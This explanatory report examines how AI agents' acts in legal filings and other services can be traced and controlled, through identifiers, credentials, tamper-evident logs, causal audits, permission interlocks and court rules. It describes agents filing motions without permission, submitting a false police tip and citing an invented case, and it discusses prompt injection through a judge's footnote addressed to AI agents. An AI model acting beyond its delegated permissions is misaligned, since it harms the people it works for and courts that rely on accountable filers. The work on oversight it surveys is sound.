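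Disclosing the use of AI seems less useful. It could show a judge or an opponent where to look harder, which might help an opponent with a limited budget. But careful and careless lawyers would make the same disclosure, and dishonest ones would make none. As AI becomes part of ordinary search and word-processing software, nearly every filing would include the disclosure, so it would no longer be informative. Florida's approach is better because the duty applies to the citations themselves, whatever produced them.

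Under a part of Florida's rule that predates the amendment, each signer also represents that they have "read the document". This is the most important part of the rule for an agent that files by itself. It comes close to requiring human approval, and it covers the whole filing rather than just the citations. But the rule treats the signer as making this statement "on filing", without a separate step to confirm it. A motion that an agent submits under a lawyer's name therefore carries the same assurance whether or not she has read it.

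## How can an agent's act be traced to someone who must answer for it?

When a motion arrives at 2 a.m. from a lawyer's account, the court's own records don't show whether a person or an AI agent sent it. To decide who should answer for it, a judge has to find out:

- which agent submitted it, including the model and software version
- which person or company it was working for
- what that person or company had permitted it to do
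- what information it used
- who could have stopped it

Most of the information needed to trace an agent's act exists, but different parties hold it. The firm has the instructions, the product maker may have a log of tool calls, and the court has the login. Du and Chen (2026) write in *Audita* that developers built today's logs for debugging. Such logs can't prove who made each entry, what order the entries were made in, or that the record is complete. Those gaps are acceptable when a programmer is fixing a bug, but not when a judge must decide a case in which the lawyer's main defence is a log that she or her vendor could have edited.

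### Identifiers, credentials and logs

An agent identifier distinguishes one agent from all others. A name alone is easy to copy, so a secure identifier comes with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since.

Some identifiers are already in use. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, gives each agent a "card" that lists its skills and the organisation behind it. Blycha and colleagues point out that the organisation fills in its own name and that signing the card is optional. SPIFFE, an older standard, gives a running program a short-lived identity document valid only within the operator's own systems and those linked to them. Both standards identify software, but a court needs to identify a person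 or company it can question.

A delegation credential is a signed statement that a particular agent may do certain things for someone until a certain time. Access tokens are a simple version. For example, a token can let an app read someone's email but not send any. An agent that passes work to a second agent can issue it a further credential. In a well-designed system, that credential can only narrow the original permission, so an agent that may draft but not file can't authorise a helper to file. Revoking the original credential also cancels every credential derived from it.

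Revoking an agent's credential takes effect only when a service next checks it. If the service checks at every request, it will reject the agent's next one, but if it checks only at login, the agent may be able to continue until the session ends. A valid credential also doesn't prove legal authority, because the person who issued it may have had no right to do so.

The Agent Payments Protocol comes closer to recording a person's decision. The user signs a mandate for a purchase, and the agent presents it to the payment service as proof of what the user wanted. The mandate resembles the form that American taxpayers sign before a preparer files their return.

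A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. For each entry, the software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the entry. Each hash also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash, so if a law firm rewrites entry 40, hash 40 and all later hashes change. The firm could recompute them all, so it must regularly give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an insurer. A judge can then compare the insurer's copy with the firm's. But the hashes don't make the entries true. If an agent records a search it never ran, the log preserves that false statement, and an act that bypasses the log leaves no trace in it.

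### One motion, step by step

Suppose the lawyer's firm runs a drafting agent, and an outside filing service runs another that can use her court login. The service has promised to file only what she has approved. If both companies used all of these tools, their records might look like this.

| Time | Event | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The lawyer sets up the drafting agent | The agent's identifier and public key, her name, the firm, the model and software version |
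| Monday 10:05 | She signs its credential | The case number; permission to search, draft and send drafts to the filing service; no permission to file; expiry on Friday |
| Tuesday 1:40 | The agent researches and drafts | Each search, a hash of each document found, and the draft, which cites a case that is in none of those documents |
| Tuesday 1:55 | It sends the draft to the filing agent | Both agents' identifiers, a hash of the draft, the credential and the drafting agent's signature |
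| Tuesday 2:00 | The filing agent submits the motion | The account, a hash of the motion, the court's receipt number, and an entry showing that no permission check ran |
| Tuesday 8:30 | The lawyer revokes the credential | The time and her signature |

The judge can get fairly good answers from the records. The drafting agent worked for the firm and had no permission to file. The false citation came from the model's memory, not from a search. The filing service could have stopped the motion by checking the credential. The lawyer also has better evidence that she never authorised the filing, because the service holds its own signed copy of the credential, which she can't alter.

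If her credential had permitted filing, the same records would count against her.

All of these records belong to the two companies, and the court asked for none of them. If the court's portal had required the credential, it could have rejected the motion at 2:00.

### Reconstructing the cause

The cause of an act is easy to find when there are only two agents. Du and Chen designed Audita to record messages in larger groups, mainly fleets of robots in factories and warehouses, though they expect it to work for purely digital agents too. Agents sign every message and cite the earlier messages that prompted it, and the system seals the record at regular intervals.

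After an incident, the operator defines the bad outcome, and the software follows the citations back from it. It discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. It then reruns the incident with some of the remaining messages changed, to see whether the outcome still occurs. Each cause receives a score:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages that must change together to prevent the outcome, and W is the set of other messages that must be held fixed for that change to work. If two agents each send an order that would have caused the harm on its own, both orders have to change to prevent it, so each agent scores ½. In the lawyer's case, stopping either the handover of the draft or the submission would have prevented the unauthorised filing, so the drafting agent and the filing agent each score 1. The scores are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

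The main objection to relying on logs is that even a perfect log can establish only what caused an outcome, so a judge can't decide whom to blame from two scores of 1. Du and Chen agree, and add a separate test. Everyone involved has duties registered in advance, and the system reports whether each of them breached a duty and whether the breach made a difference. The drafting agent helped cause the filing but breached no duty, because it was allowed to send drafts to the service. The filing service is at fault if checking permissions was one of its registered duties, but the same evidence would not show fault if nobody had registered that duty.

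In one of Du and Chen's tests, changing only the standard of duty, with the facts held constant, reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases. So whoever writes the duties strongly influences who is found at fault. They describe Audita's results as an input to legal judgment, not a replacement for it.

Working code for Audita has been released, but the system has been tested only on simulated incidents and on language models solving maths problems. On the maths problems, its average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.589 for a language model that simply read the log and judged who was responsible. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language model always named someone, even though "NONE" was an allowed answer. Forged entries made an unsigned copy of the log point to an innocent party in all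 450 attempts, but did not affect the signed version.

These results are good, but the correct answers came from the same theory of causation that Audita applies. The results show that Audita applies the theory consistently and resists forgery, but they provide little evidence about whether a judge would agree with Audita's conclusions.

A bigger difficulty for filings is that an exact rerun needs a model that produces identical output each time. Researchers can arrange this with an open model on their own computers, but most widely used agents run on models hosted by other companies, for which Audita can usually give only a statistical estimate. On 184 logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models that only read the log. Audita also can't detect what agents arrange outside the recorded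 channel.

### Tracing an agent without exposing its owner

The simplest way to make agents traceable is to have each one name its owner to every service it contacts. Many people would have good reasons to object, such as those using an agent to ask a clinic about a test or report a neighbour to the police. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides the owner's name from services but lets the authorities recover it.

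The agent's owner first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, in a check that includes a face scan. The ministry sends a reference number, without a name, to the State Information Center, a separate public institution, which links the number to the agent's public key. Neither institution alone then knows who owns which agent.

Whenever the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents fresh proof that it belongs to a verified person, and the service records that proof. If the agent does something harmful, a legal authority can order the centre to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to name the person that number identifies.

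A thief or a curious official at either institution would get only half of the link, which is an advantage over a single database. But both institutions belong to the same state, which faces no technical barrier to ordering them to cooperate, and neither notifies the person concerned. Nor can an auditor check the whole process without holding both halves. He and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and argue that the design is defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities. They decline to say whether China's courts do. Some of them work for the institutions that run the system, so outsiders will have to answer that question.

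The system had been built and was in internal testing when the paper was written, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. The paper reports no data from actual use. Registration was voluntary, though a service could refuse agents that lacked the credential.

Even when a trace works, it may lead to the wrong person. Someone who passes one identity check can link any number of agents, so a fraudster could pay a stranger to register them. Helper agents that share their parent's key also can't be told apart from it in the record.

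The scheme would have done little for the people whose names appeared on the Los Angeles air quality comments. A service can't see which agents belong to the same person, so one campaigner could have sent 1,000 comments through 1,000 agents. The proof also wouldn't show whether an agent's owner was the resident named in the comment. The scheme would have been more useful to the Philadelphia police, who could have traced a false tip without requiring every honest witness to give a name. Hiding the owner has little point in court, where the rules already require a named signer.

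A private victim can't use the system directly. An opponent who had lost $8,000, for example, would first have to persuade the authorities to begin a trace. He et al. accept this limitation because a route open to victims would also be open to anyone who wanted to expose an agent's owner.

### Checking permission before the act

Tracing an act to a person begins only after the harm has occurred. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), Blycha and colleagues' proposal to register agents as legal objects, adds a check before each act. Its public register lists agents without naming their owners, but the registrar knows who owns each agent.

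The owner sets out what the agent may do in a document that combines ordinary legal wording with code. Software attached to the agent, the "legal interlock", compares each proposed act with that document, then allows the act, blocks it, or passes it to a person or another system for a decision. The lawyer's drafting agent could not have filed anything itself. When agents from two companies deal with each other, both interlocks check the act, and each company signs a record of the rules it applied. The system compares the two records, normally after the act.

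The parties can require several interlocks to agree before an agent performs the most serious acts. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. Except in an emergency, a commander could mobilise fifty or more armoured troops only if his half of the tally matched the ruler's. A law firm could require the lawyer's system and the filing service's system to agree before a document is filed.

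AULA is still mostly a design. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are running but have produced no published results. The protocol agents would use to present their authority has no full specification, and Blycha and colleagues say their claims about preventing failures still need a formal threat model.

Also, an interlock can only enforce limits that someone has written. One that enforced the Philadelphia agent's instructions literally would probably have let the false tip through, because the instructions didn't mention forms.

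Another objection is that people can run agents outside the scheme. Blycha and colleagues reply that registered organisations can refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This could work for a bank, which knows its customers and controls access to their accounts. It works badly for a public web form, such as one witnesses use to contact the police, because an agent using a browser can pass for a person. To keep such agents out, the police would have to check that every sender was human, which could put off some frightened witnesses.

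Registration may still be worthwhile even if criminals can evade it, because it would help most with accidents, where the owner is willing to be found but may not know what the agent has done. Anthropic was not hiding when its agent contacted the police, and most law firms that use AI are not hiding either.

### What public rules require now

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. An organisation that uses such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor how the system works. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, which is longer than the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the Philadelphia tip.

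Du and Chen write that the EU AI Act's record-keeping obligation is already in force. The Act became law in 2024, but most of its high-risk rules, including this one, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the record-keeping obligation does not yet bind anyone.

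Even after the Act's logging rules apply, they probably won't cover the lawyer's agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps a law firm draft a motion.

Singapore's IMDA wrote its January 2026 framework for AI agents, so the framework fits these cases better. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to whoever is responsible for it. The agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person who grants them, and the organisation should record the delegation. A firm that followed this advice would have roughly the Monday entries in the table above. The framework is voluntary and sets no penalty for firms that ignore it.

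Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the internet's domain name system to track AI agents and whether it needs a national registry, according to a November 2026 news report cited by Blycha and colleagues.

### What courts and agencies can do

A court or agency can also set its own conditions for agents. On 30 November 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, tried to address agents directly. At a hearing in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, a disability discrimination case, the plaintiff's lawyer had typed on his phone after each of her questions and read out an AI system's answers. She found that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). He continued even after she told him to argue the case himself (Wilkins, 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*).

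Rosenstengel did not sanction the lawyer, but she banned the use of AI during oral arguments and trials in her court. She also added a footnote for any AI agent reading the order. If users seem to want legal analysis during a hearing or trial, she asks the agent to warn them that courts generally frown on this and to refer them to the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge (Radar Digital, *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots*, 2026).

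The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing for Reason, says it is unclear whether the note will affect any AI program, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. An agent has to read the last page of a 34-page ruling to find it. *Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court* (Agraz, 2026) reports that the lawyer told Reuters his system worked offline from ten years of legal records. That system would not have seen the note. Developers also try to stop agents from obeying instructions in the documents they read, because prompt injection attacks use such instructions. The note's request is harmless, but an agent has to distinguish it from a hostile one.

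A notice would probably work better on the page where the agent acts. The Philadelphia police could state on their tip form that AI agents may not submit it. An agent filling in the form would probably read the notice, and developers could train their models to respect such notices. If an agent submitted the form anyway, its deployer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have known the police objected. Adding the notice would cost almost nothing, but someone would need to test whether agents obey it.

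Courts can do more, because they know who their registered filers are. Federal courts already email lawyers a notice when a document enters the case, but by then the opponent has it too. A court could instead record the motion as received at 2 a.m., so that nobody misses a deadline, but keep it out of the case until the lawyer confirms it on a device her agent can't use. She would have refused to confirm it, and her opponent would have spent nothing. Lawyers would dislike the extra step, and emergency filings would need an exception. The court would also have to forbid products that complete the confirmation automatically, as some products already do with one-time login codes.

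Courts and agencies could also give agents a separate, visible way to file, with their own identifiers and limited permissions. The US patent office doesn't allow AI tools to have their own accounts. This keeps a human responsible for each account, but a tool that submits documents must use a person's account, where its actions look like that person's own.
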